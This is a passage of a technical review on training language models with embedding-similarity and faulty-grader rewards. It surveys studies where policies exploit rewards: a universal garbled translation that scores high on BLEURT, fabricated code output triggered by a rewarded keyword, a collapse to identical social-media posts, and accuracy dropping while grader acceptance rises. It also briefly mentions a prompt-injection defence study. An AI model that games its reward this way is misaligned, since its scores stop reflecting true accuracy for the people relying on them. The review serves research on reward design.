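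Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested a situation close to the policy's. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence and chose the one most similar, on average, to all the samples. This maximises the expected reward, with the samples standing in for the unknown reference. With BLEU as the similarity measure, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong. With two versions of COMET, a neural metric that computes a score from sentence embeddings, 7.2% and 16.6% were wrong. One chosen translation had a musician leaving a band in 1980 instead of 1970. They noticed such errors even where most of the samples had the right number, so other features of the translation had outweighed it in the score. The percentages don't carry over to embedding rewards, because Amrhein and Sennrich chose among finished translations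 and didn't train on the scores, and because COMET is a learned metric rather than a plain cosine.

In the extreme case, a model can learn to give the same answer to every input. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models on several metrics. An English–German model trained on BLEURT learned to produce a garbled German hotel review whatever the source sentence was. One version appeared 689 times among 3,003 test translations. That version scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

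Cosine similarity is safer in this respect. If the references in a dataset have an average cosine of m with one another, no single text can have an average cosine with them above √m, which is 0.77 for m = 0.6. This limit is higher when the dataset covers one narrow topic, but an answer suited to the question should usually score above it. Consistent with this, Yan and colleagues found that training on BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words by cosine similarity, was stable and kept the other metrics steady or slightly improved them.

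### Random and systematic grader errors

No published experiment seems to have trained a question-answering model on embedding similarity alone while tracking its factual accuracy. The claim that such a model would sacrifice accuracy for these strategies is therefore an inference. The best evidence for it comes from experiments with graders that score answers 1 or 0 and make known errors.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a grader accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

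J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In theory, the policy learns more slowly as J falls towards 0, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. Models can often tolerate a lot of random error. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the grader reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed 30%, even though J was still 0.4.

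J is the average reward for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, so the same difference can be calculated for cosines. In the four-answer example it is 0.85 − 0.95, or about −0.10. The theory doesn't apply directly, though, because a cosine's errors aren't random. They depend on wording, which the policy can change.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could add one type of error at a time and still track true accuracy. They trained for up to 500 steps, using 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 further questions.

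| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

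In the experiment closest to the plausible-figure strategy, accepting near misses did far more damage than accepting half of all wrong answers at random. By about step 50, the policy had learned to get close, so the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. An embedding reward probably wouldn't stall in the same way, because cosines almost never tie. Training would continue, but the remaining differences in wording would drive it.

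Training with the near-miss grader also reduced the share of questions that OLMo got right at least once in 16 attempts, from 75.8% to 70.4%. However, a single attempt was right much more often than before.

The two keywords had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly went on to reason correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and then made up its output. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a feature as the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to the answers that have it. They then trained OLMo with many different three-word phrases as the trigger for false acceptance. Four of the results show the pattern:

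| Phrase that earns a reward | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that was common at the start of training and associated with wrong answers ruined the model. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. Phrases associated with right answers spread, but accuracy remained below the level reached with an accurate grader.

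In the four-answer example, a perfect grader would give each right answer an advantage of +0.58 and the denial −1.73. The conditional advantage of close wording is the average for the two near-copies, one right and one the denial, which is −0.58, so rewarding close wording would be harmful in that group. Over a whole dataset the conditional advantage could be positive, for instance if the answers that sound most like the references also come from prompts that the policy usually answers correctly. A developer could measure it before training by having experts mark a sample of answers and averaging the true advantages of those with the highest cosine similarity.

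The grader's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed the models. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse. Its errors seem to have pushed the models towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

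Models also exploit a reward error more easily when it is consistent. When the grader falsely rewarded "python" only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit the error and did nearly as well as with a perfect grader. An encoder gives the same text the same score every time, so a wording that scores too high once will score too high at every later step.

Using an accurate grader every tenth step was mostly enough to rescue runs that had stalled, but runs that had collapsed needed it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

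Some faulty graders do little harm because the policy can't exploit the fault. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete software tests accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems. They conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error. House style, question words and topic terms seem easy for a policy to find. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

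### Why a policy may keep its facts

A policy that can already produce the correct answer can state it in the house style, at the usual length and with the expected terms. That answer should then score higher than a wrong one with otherwise identical wording. The danger is greatest where the policy is uncertain, because the reward then does little to correct a wrong guess.

Translation is a favourable case because the source sentence supplies the facts. Wieting and colleagues trained systems to translate four languages into English. Systems trained with the embedding reward translated numbers more accurately than those trained with BLEU, by an average of 1.48 F1 points. People also rated their translations higher than those from ordinary training for Czech, German and Russian, though only the Russian gain (from 1.22 to 1.31 on a scale of 0 to 5) was statistically significant. For Turkish,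 where the starting system was weakest, the rating fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A rating of 1 means the topic is right but the meaning is different, so even the improved systems were often wrong. The training also gave a weight of 20% to 40% to imitating the reference translations directly, which would have helped keep the facts correct.

Ordinary errors may also be easier to detect than a near-copy with one false word. *From Small to Large* (2026) had language models reconstruct medical exam questions and used a judge model to accept or reject the results. Accepted reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.571 to the originals, compared with 0.431 for rejected ones. But the accepted reconstructions also shared more words with the originals (18.5% compared with 10.9%). The averages also combine different questions, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt.

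Even a capable model can get worse when training rewards wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues repeated their tests on an instruction-tuned model. Rewarding the word "python" had no effect because the model never wrote it. Accepting near misses made the model worse during training, except at the strictest setting they tried, where the number had to be within 0.01% of the right one. They suggest that the model could already get close, so it had little to gain from such a reward.

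Many training programs also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) explains, the standard form of GRPO subtracts a multiple β of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. With a fixed reward r, the best policy under this penalty gives an answer y a probability proportional to

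(starting probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose a false answer scores 0.15 higher than a true one. If the starting model is 100 times as likely to write the true answer, the false one overtakes it only if β is below 0.15/ln 100, or about 0.03. If the true answer is only twice as likely, the false one overtakes it at any β below about 0.22. These thresholds are for raw cosines. In the four-answer example, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the gap by about 11, so the thresholds rise by the same factor.

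The penalty also discourages keyword lists and other text that the starting model would rarely write. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a related safeguard when it trained a text generator on the similarity between image and text embeddings. Incoherent text could in principle earn a high reward, and the researchers found it helpful to add a reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability. Neither safeguard checks facts. "May" and "may not" are both fluent English, so if the starting model gives them similar probabilities, the penalty does little to stop the policy from choosing the wrong one. A larger β also limits useful learning, including correction of the starting model's mistakes.

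## What training runs with embedding rewards have shown

Several teams have trained language models with embedding rewards. Most report text that judges prefer or that fits its format better, but they report much less about whether the text is factually accurate. They usually measure success by preference, similarity or the reward itself, and most runs also use another reward to do some of the checking.

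Embedding rewards predate today's chat models. In 2019, Wieting and colleagues trained translation systems partly on the cosine similarity between a translation and its reference. The same year, a team led by Siyao Li trained a summarisation model with BERTScore as the reward, which Pappone and colleagues say gave better results than ROUGE. Not every reward with "semantic" in its name uses embeddings. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) calls one of its rewards "semantic answer similarity", but the formula is the Jaccard index multiplied by a penalty for repetition. This reward was less effective at teaching medical reasoning than one for following links in a knowledge graph.

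Three of the recent runs have already come up: the exam explanations, the Tibetan headlines and translations, and Plashchinsky's small models that imitate a larger one. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) also trained a model, in this case to write statements that sum up a group's opinions. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) trained one to write social media posts, and *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained one to write documents resembling those in a private collection.

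| Run | Policy | Encoder | Similarity reward | Other rewards | Separate check of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pappone and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 4 × (cosine with reference − cosine with average explanation) | Right option, format, written reasoning | Chosen option only |
| Gudiño-Rosero | Llama 3.1 8B | MPNet | 2 × (cosine with reference − cosine with average statement) | Majority's stance, format | Stance only |
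| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | CINO, adapted to Tibetan and Chinese | 1.5 × cosine above a threshold, rescaled | Single language | None |
| Plashchinsky | GPT-2 Small and Large | Numberbatch or text-embedding-3-large | Cosine to the fourth power | None | None |
| Krishnan and Evans | Qwen2.5-0.5B | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Highest value of cosine × success among past posts | Penalties for repetition and copying the prompt | None |
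| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | gte-Qwen2-1.5B | Average cosine with the private documents | Zero unless the text follows the prompt | None |

### Runs where another reward checks the answer

Pappone and colleagues ran the best comparison of rewards. They trained their model on 28 Italian textbooks, then on exam questions with tutors' explanations, and finally with 1,000 updates of reinforcement learning, using six answers per question. In other runs they kept the other three rewards but replaced the similarity reward with ROUGE-L (which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference) or an LLM judge. Three language models then compared anonymised pairs of explanations for logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus. The results are given as Elo ratings, which come from chess; a bigger lead means a higher chance of winning.

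| Model | Elo |
|---|---|
| Embedding reward | 1554.4 |
| Embedding and ROUGE rewards | 1542.3 |
| ROUGE reward | 1507.1 |
| Textbooks only | 1503.8 |
| Textbooks and tutors' explanations, no reinforcement learning | 1484.7 |
| LLM-judge reward | 1480.6 |
| Original model | 1466.8 |

On the usual Elo scale, the embedding reward's lead means winning about 57% of comparisons against ROUGE and about 60% against the LLM-judge reward. These are real improvements in what the judges prefer. But the run with the LLM-judge reward ended at about the level of the model before reinforcement learning, so it was a weak baseline. A better judge might have beaten the embedding reward.

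Accuracy was nearly the same with all three rewards, at 0.581 with the embedding reward and 0.580 with each of the others, compared with 0.465 for the original model. The accuracy may have come from something the runs share, since all of them started from the same trained model and gave a full point for choosing the right option.

The accuracy figure also doesn't measure whether the explanations are true. An answer could pick the right option on a question about enzymes and then explain that enzymes raise the activation energy of a reaction, when in fact they lower it. It would still get the full option reward, and its cosine similarity would probably fall only slightly. The judges may have caught some errors of this kind under "logical soundness", so the Elo ratings may partly reflect truth, along with clarity and focus. The paper's abstract says that the reward improved the faithfulness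 of explanations, but none of the paper's tests measured faithfulness separately. The limitations section says that the reward could still be gamed in unforeseen ways.

Gudiño-Rosero borrowed this design for a task where a single "not" matters a great deal. The policy reads several people's opinions on a question, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and writes a consensus statement. One of the opinions is a prompt injection, a text that tries to override the model's instructions. The reference answer is the statement a model wrote without the attack. A separate classifier labels each statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and the main result is the share of statements whose stance changes under attack.

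Without any defence, 57.9% changed. Deleting the opinions that a detector flagged lowered this to 47.7%, and replacing the remaining opinions with a stance and a short summary lowered it to 41.6%. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 20.2%.

The last step brought a large gain on a problem close to negation, but the similarity reward probably contributed little. Another reward gave a full point for matching the majority's stance, whereas the similarity reward falls by only about 0.1 if reversing a statement lowers the cosine by 0.05. The prompt also told the policy to list each participant's stance and count them before writing, and Gudiño-Rosero attributes the gain to this explicit counting. One comparison supports that explanation, since an untrained model with a calculator for the count achieved more than half of the improvement from 41.6% to 20.2%, reaching 29.6% without any similarity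 reward.

The trained model still had trouble with disagreement. Under attack, between 27% and 29% of the statements that should have disagreed became ambiguous. Even without an attack, the trained model changed the original model's stance in about 15% of cases. No run omitted the similarity reward, so it is unclear whether the reward helped, hurt or had no effect.

### Runs that depend mainly on similarity

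Plashchinsky used only an embedding reward, so his runs are the purest test of it. He trained GPT-2 models to mix colours, give antonyms, name categories, copy sentences and turn happy sentences into sad ones. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reference answers. He compared the embedding reward with a strict grader that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In 100,000 attempts per task, the strict grader almost never gave a reward, and the models trained with it hardly improved. The embedding reward rose on every task. This is good evidence that partial credit helps when a weak model rarely gets an answer exactly right.

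The paper plots the reward and two measures of how the policy changed, but it doesn't report accuracy, although the strict grader could easily have marked the outputs of the models trained on embeddings. Without accuracy, the reward is hard to interpret. On the copying task, the average reward settled between 0.6 and 0.8, where a perfect copy scores 1. If all the outputs scored alike, their cosines would be between 0.88 and 0.95, and many sentences with a changed number or an added "not" also fall in that range. But the average would look the same if about 70% of the copies were perfect and the rest scored close to 0.

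The antonym run is more convincing. Its average reward reached 0.7 to 0.8, which is hard to achieve with related but wrong words. The reward is the cosine raised to the fourth power, so a cosine of 0.7 earns only 0.24. The model probably learned many of the right antonyms, at least for the words it trained on.

On the happy-to-sad task, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while the variety of the outputs fell almost to nothing. Plashchinsky suggests that the model found a family of sad sentences that score well and kept using them. A stock sentence such as "I feel empty today" might score well for many prompts. He didn't keep the trained models, so anyone who wants to read their answers would have to retrain them with his published code.

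Zhang and colleagues had a stronger comparison, a model that learned to imitate the reference texts directly from the same data. Both models had a brief round of supervised training or more before the tests, and the embedding-trained one improved on its own starting point by every measure. The comparison with full supervised training was mixed:

| Measure | Embedding reward | Full supervised training |
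|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation: cosine with reference | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines: cosine with reference | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 51.2% | 35.1% |

On translation, the model trained to raise the cosine ended up with a lower cosine than the model trained to imitate. The cosine-trained model made one pass through the data instead of three, and its learning rate was 40 times lower. These differences may help explain both its lower cosine and why it kept more of its Chinese reading ability, scoring 46.97 on a comprehension test against the other model's 41.82.

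The judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the supervised model for translation and the embedding-trained model for headlines. This fits the difference between the tasks, because a translation has to preserve the facts of its source, while a headline writer can choose which facts to include and rephrase them, which leaves more room for style. GPT-5.2 saw the source text in both cases but gave only an overall verdict, so the results don't show how many names, numbers or negations either model got wrong.

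Their ablation has a related weakness. Rewarding BLEU instead of the cosine gave translations with a lower similarity to the references (0.638 against 0.716), and combining the two gave 0.618. But the cosine reward was designed to raise similarity, so the comparison is partly a test of whether training worked. With BLEU and the cosine but no reward for keeping to one language, similarity fell to 0.231, and the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues describe such mixing as reward hacking. But if they measured similarity with the encoder they used for training, the mixed text didn't score high on the cosine reward, and the drop looks more like failed training than successful exploitation of the reward.

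Krishnan and Evans saw a policy settle on an empty formula. They rewarded posts on the social network Bluesky for resembling earlier posts that had attracted many likes, replies and reposts. For about 80 updates the policy wrote varied posts, with rewards from 0.21 to 0.48. By update 100 it was giving the article's title and a link, and soon all eight posts in each group were identical. They interpret this as the model discovering a safe option, because identical rewards produce no update. That explains why the model kept using the formula but not why it adopted it, so the earlier rewards and penalties must have favoured the formula. When the researchers made the penalties heavier, the model began to repeat its own instructions instead.

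The paper also includes a post with a factual error of the kind that embeddings tend to miss. The source article was about DoorDash buying Deliveroo for $3.9 billion. After 200 updates, the policy wrote an excited post about a $3.9 billion deal that didn't mention who was buying whom. After further training on harder prompts, it wrote a post with the correct headline but then reversed the deal, claiming that DoorDash was getting a big offer from Deliveroo. The paper presents this post as an improvement because it "reintroduced specific details". The original model had made the same error before training, and training didn't remove it. The paper doesn't give the post's reward.

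The clearest sign that similarity can rise while quality falls comes from Xu and colleagues. They trained a policy to write synthetic news articles, medical abstracts, chat logs and meeting transcripts without seeing the private originals. The reward was the output's average cosine similarity to those originals, plus random noise to protect privacy. Apart from the noise and a cap on each similarity, this reward is e · v̄, the expected reward under an unknown reference, so the policy can increase it by writing typical documents and ignoring the prompt.

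As a safeguard, the reward was zero unless GPT-4o judged that the document followed its prompt, and for some collections the length had to be right too. When the researchers removed this condition, similarity rose, but the documents became less useful for training another language model. A stronger KL penalty didn't solve the problem in their early experiments, because it also stopped the policy from learning to write like the originals. They measured usefulness by how well the other model predicted the next word of real documents, so the result is evidence of reward hacking but not specifically of false statements.

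Two other projects changed what the cosine compares. *Kongzi* (2025), a model for questions about history, extracts a knowledge graph (a network of entities and their relations) from both the answer and the reference, and rewards the cosine between the graphs' embeddings. This should reduce the incentive to copy wording, though "A defeated B" and "B defeated A" could still have similar embeddings. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) compares a model's internal states for a predicted continuation with those for the real one, without a separate sentence encoder. Its examples are only five tokens long, so a single wrong token should affect the similarity more than it would in a paragraph.

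### BERTScore is a different reward

BERTScore also uses embeddings, but it compares tokens instead of whole texts. For each token in the reference, it finds the most similar token in the output and averages these cosines, which gives the recall. Doing the same from the output's side gives the precision. The usual score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An added "not" has no counterpart in the reference, so it lowers BERTScore's precision, but only in proportion to its share of the tokens. Suppose "not" in the negated Northwind copy has a best match of 0.5 and the other nine words match perfectly. The precision is then 0.95, the recall 1 and the F1 about 0.97. Real token embeddings also depend on context, so "may" and "end" would match a little less well. Sentence embeddings have a similar problem, but results for BERTScore don't automatically apply to them.

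*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* has the most direct test of BERTScore as the only reward. It trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to answer open-ended questions, with answers averaging 185 words. Other rewards tested included a general reward model, which scores an answer without a reference, and PrefBERT, a small network that reads the reference and the output together. PrefBERT was trained on 19,000 examples rated for quality from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers on the same scale, and four of the researchers rated a sample from the larger models without knowing which model wrote each answer.

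| Reward | Smaller model, GPT-4 | Larger model, GPT-4 | Larger model, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| None (supervised training instead) | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

Training on BERTScore made the smaller model much worse, as judged by GPT-4, and left the larger one about the same, even though the larger model's BERTScore rose by about 0.25 during training. The researchers describe its answers as generic. For instance, when a prompt asked the models to categorize a list of AI technologies, those trained on BERTScore and ROUGE-L tended to define each technology instead.

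The references may be part of the reason, since many came from a Reddit forum where people explain things informally and not always correctly. On those questions, GPT-4's rating of the smaller model fell from 3.61 to 2.34 after training with BERTScore as the reward, and to 2.18 after supervised training. Both methods train the model to produce answers similar to the references, so both may have taught it a style that GPT-4 rates poorly.

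The last column also shows that LLM judges can disagree with people. GPT-4 rated the model trained with the general reward model highest among the trained models, but people rated it well below the starting model, mainly because its answers averaged 710 words. Pappone and colleagues used only LLM judges, so their Elo ratings could contain a similar bias. Neither study reports a separate score for the factual accuracy of its written answers, although GPT-4's instructions mentioned factuality along with clarity, conciseness and other qualities.

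Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, came closer to measuring facts. Their policy reconstructs a short text from the internal state of a language model that has read it. Another model answers one question about the gist and one about a detail, using only the reconstruction, and a judge checks the answers against the original text. When they trained the policy to prefer reconstructions with a higher BERTScore, the BERTScore hardly moved and the scores for gist and detail fell slightly. When they trained it on the question-answering scores instead, the gist and detail scores both rose. This is evidence that a text-similarity reward can fail to teach details that a more direct reward can teach. But they trained on pairs of better and worse outputs, not with GRPO, and the policy wasn't exploiting the BERTScore, since it hardly rose.

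*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) combines BERTScore with three other rewards, including one for format. It divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding them up, so a BERTScore difference of 0.01 can matter as much as a large difference in another reward.

### What an informative ablation would remove

A policy's reward can rise while its answers become less accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this with GRPO and a grader that accepts some wrong answers. The grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run needed only 320 sampled answers. The grader wasn't an embedding reward, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over, but the researchers saw the fall only because they also measured correctness.

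For the exam explanations, two further runs would help. One would remove the similarity reward and keep the points for the right option, the format and the written reasoning. If judges liked those explanations just as much, the similarity reward contributed nothing. The other would keep the similarity reward and remove the point for the right option, to test whether rewarding resemblance to a good explanation is enough to teach the model the right answer. Experts would need to count the false statements in both sets of explanations, with separate totals for negations, numbers and names. The same two runs would work for the consensus statements, with the majority's stance in place of the right option.

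These runs still wouldn't separate facts from wording, because a reference supplies both. A better test would corrupt only the facts in the references. One policy would train on the original explanations and another on copies with a "not" inserted, a number changed or two names swapped, and neither would get any other reward for correctness. If policies learn facts from the similarity reward, the second should make more errors, especially on the questions it trained on. If both make equally many, they are learning only topic and style from it. The difference may be small for long explanations, because changing one number in 100 words lowers the toy encoder's score by 0.01. That becomes 0.04 points after multiplying by 4, while the right option earned a full point.

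## Embedding models trained on contradictions

None of the runs in the previous section used an encoder trained to detect false statements. Swapping one off-the-shelf encoder for another failed in Frias's audit, but developers can also train an encoder on many pairs of texts that look alike but contradict each other. Researchers have done this with negations for several years, and by 2026 some were also using changed names and numbers, and mistakes made by language models.

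### How a hard negative changes the loss

Contrastive training takes an anchor text, a matching text (the positive) and one or more non-matching texts (the negatives). Let s⁺ be the cosine between the anchor and the positive, and s₁, s₂ and so on the cosines between the anchor and the negatives. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

L = −ln( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …) )

where τ is the temperature. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, only if the positive scores well above every negative.

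In this example, the Northwind reference is the anchor, the faithful rewording is the positive, the negated copy is the hard negative, and the sentence about the cafeteria is a random negative. The table uses the invented cosines from earlier and a temperature of 0.05, a common setting. The last column gives each text's share of the sum in the denominator.

| Text | Role | Cosine with the anchor | Share of the sum |
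|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | Positive | 0.90 | 23.1% |
| Negated copy | Hard negative | 0.96 | 76.8% |
| Off-topic answer | Random negative | 0.62 | 0.1% |

The loss is −ln 0.231, or 1.46. Its derivative with respect to a negative's cosine is that text's share divided by τ, so an update pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to its share. It pushes the negated copy about 900 times as hard as the cafeteria sentence. The negated copy differs from the anchor only by the word "not", so the encoder can move the two apart only by giving that word more influence.

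The push weakens as the encoder improves. The negated copy's share is 12% when its cosine has fallen to 0.80, and 0.2% at 0.60. At 0.60, the negated copy is 0.30 below the paraphrase, or six times the temperature. An encoder trained at a temperature of 0.01, like the E5 family, reaches the same 0.2% share with a gap of only 0.06. It can therefore rank negated copies below paraphrases and still score them almost as high.

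### Why random negatives rarely teach this

Without the negated copy, the loss in the example is 0.004. The encoder already separates the contract from the cafeteria by topic, so it learns almost nothing from the example.

An ablation by Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, supports this. They trained an encoder to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact, then used it to estimate a language model's uncertainty, on the principle that a model whose sampled answers disagree is more likely to be wrong. The AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.679 before this training, 0.705 after training with negatives from other questions, and 0.759 after training with wrong answers to the same question as negatives. Training on matching pairs alone lowered it to 0.650.

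Random negatives are too easy, so developers of search encoders "mine" harder ones by searching a large collection for texts similar to the anchor. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) explains that most search datasets label only a few of the relevant documents, so a mined text that scores very high is often a correct match that nobody labelled. To avoid treating such matches as negatives, both that project and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) drop any negative whose similarity to the anchor exceeds 95% of the positive's.

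In the Northwind example, the cut-off would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The negated copy (0.96) and the 90-day copy (0.92) both exceed it, so the rule would discard the two texts that could teach the encoder something about facts and keep the one about the cafeteria. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) left out a similar filter because it could have hidden the distractors that the model was supposed to learn from. Training on contradictions usually requires someone to write them on purpose.

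### Ranking, gap and transfer

Results for these encoders can answer three separate questions: whether a paraphrase of the reference scores above a denial of it, whether the gap is large enough to exceed the score differences that harmless rewording causes, and whether the improvement transfers to kinds of error and styles of writing absent from the training data.

A better search score doesn't show that an encoder can tell a definition from its negation. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an encoder to match terms with their dictionary definitions, one with hard negatives and one without. Both ranked the right definition in their top ten results about equally often (65.1% and 65.7%). But on a test of whether a term was closer to its definition or to a negated copy, the AUROC was 0.984 with hard negatives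 and 0.528 without.

### Encoders trained on negations

NLI data was the first large source of hard negatives, because people had already labelled many of its sentence pairs as contradictions. SimCSE, an influential method from 2021, used these pairs as hard negatives. However, people asked to contradict a sentence often change the whole scene, for example from a man playing a guitar to a man sleeping. An encoder can tell such sentences apart by vocabulary alone.

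Anschütz and colleagues wanted contradictions that stay close to the original sentence. Their CANNOT dataset has 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated and half paraphrased. Most of the negated pairs come from a collection of Wikipedia claims and refutations. They kept only pairs with a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.55. A rule-based program negated sentences from online reviews, and a language model wrote the paraphrases. The researchers trained all-mpnet-base-v2 for one pass over this data and some rated machine translations, and called the result NegMPNet.

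They tested it on DEMETR, a set of translations with deliberate errors. The scores below measure how much each error changes the cosine. On this scale, replacing the translation with an unrelated one scores about 1.

| Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Name removed | 0.07 | 0.02 |

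The gap for negation is now large, but sensitivity to numbers barely changed and sensitivity to names fell by about two thirds. A developer who adopted NegMPNet to stop denials from scoring high would therefore make the Contoso copy harder to detect.

Anschütz and colleagues take the antonym result as a sign that the encoder learned more than the word "not". They may be right, but many of the Wikipedia refutations in the training data replace a word with its antonym, so the result isn't clear evidence of transfer. When they removed those refutations from the training data of a related metric, its antonym score fell from 0.38 to 0.10. Its negation score also fell, from 0.93 to 0.35, because the refutations made up most of the data. The researchers say NegMPNet misses most other errors and needs more work before it can serve as an evaluation metric.

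In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used more varied negations. They gave GPT-3.5 short sentences and asked for four kinds of negation: a negated verb, a word such as "nobody" or "never", a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less", and a main predicate replaced by its opposite. Variety could matter because encoders don't treat all negating words alike. In CLIP, Alshehri and colleagues found a stronger signal for "not" than for "without", "lacking" or "no".

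GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, such as "I will probably go to school". The hedged versions served as positives and the negations as negatives. After dropping texts that differed too much from the original, Truong and colleagues had 31,000 anchors and 248,000 training triples. They trained the same base encoder as Anschütz and colleagues and called the resulting model HedgeMPNet.

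In one of their examples, "Global warming is real" had a higher cosine similarity before training with "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than with "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After training, its similarity with the contradiction fell to 0.39 and its similarity with the paraphrase rose to 0.85. They chose this example as an illustration, so a typical gap may be smaller.

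The benchmark results are less favorable. NevIR has pairs of documents that differ in a negation, with one query for each document, and an encoder passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. ExcluIR tests queries with an exclusion, such as one for an actor's films other than a named one. The other two rows give correlations with similarity labels, on the CANNOT data and on medical statements that people had negated or hedged. The Jina encoder was trained on about 50,000 triples in which GPT-3.5 had negated a sentence in the simplest way.

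| Test | Guessing | Base encoder | Jina | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 25% | 8% | 15% | 18% | 41% |
| ExcluIR | 50% | 69% | 57% | 47% | 73% |
| CANNOT, correlation | 0 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Medical statements, correlation | 0 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The base encoder scores below guessing on NevIR because an encoder that ignores negation prefers the same document for both queries, so it always gets one of them wrong. HedgeMPNet does much better but still fails on 59% of the pairs. NegMPNet does best on the test drawn from its own training collection. Its gains carry over well to medical statements but poorly to NevIR, and it does worse than guessing on exclusions.

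Using hedged sentences as positives is risky for a grader. Truong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to include a random cue from a list that contains "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible". If GPT-3.5 followed the instruction, some of the "matching" texts cast doubt on the anchor or deny it. Even ordinary hedges may be unwelcome, since a company that asks who may end a contract might not want to give nearly full reward to "Northwind can possibly end the contract". The gains also didn't depend on hedging data. A version trained only on negations averaged 55.6 on the four tests, compared with 54.2 for HedgeMPNet, although it lost more of its search ability.

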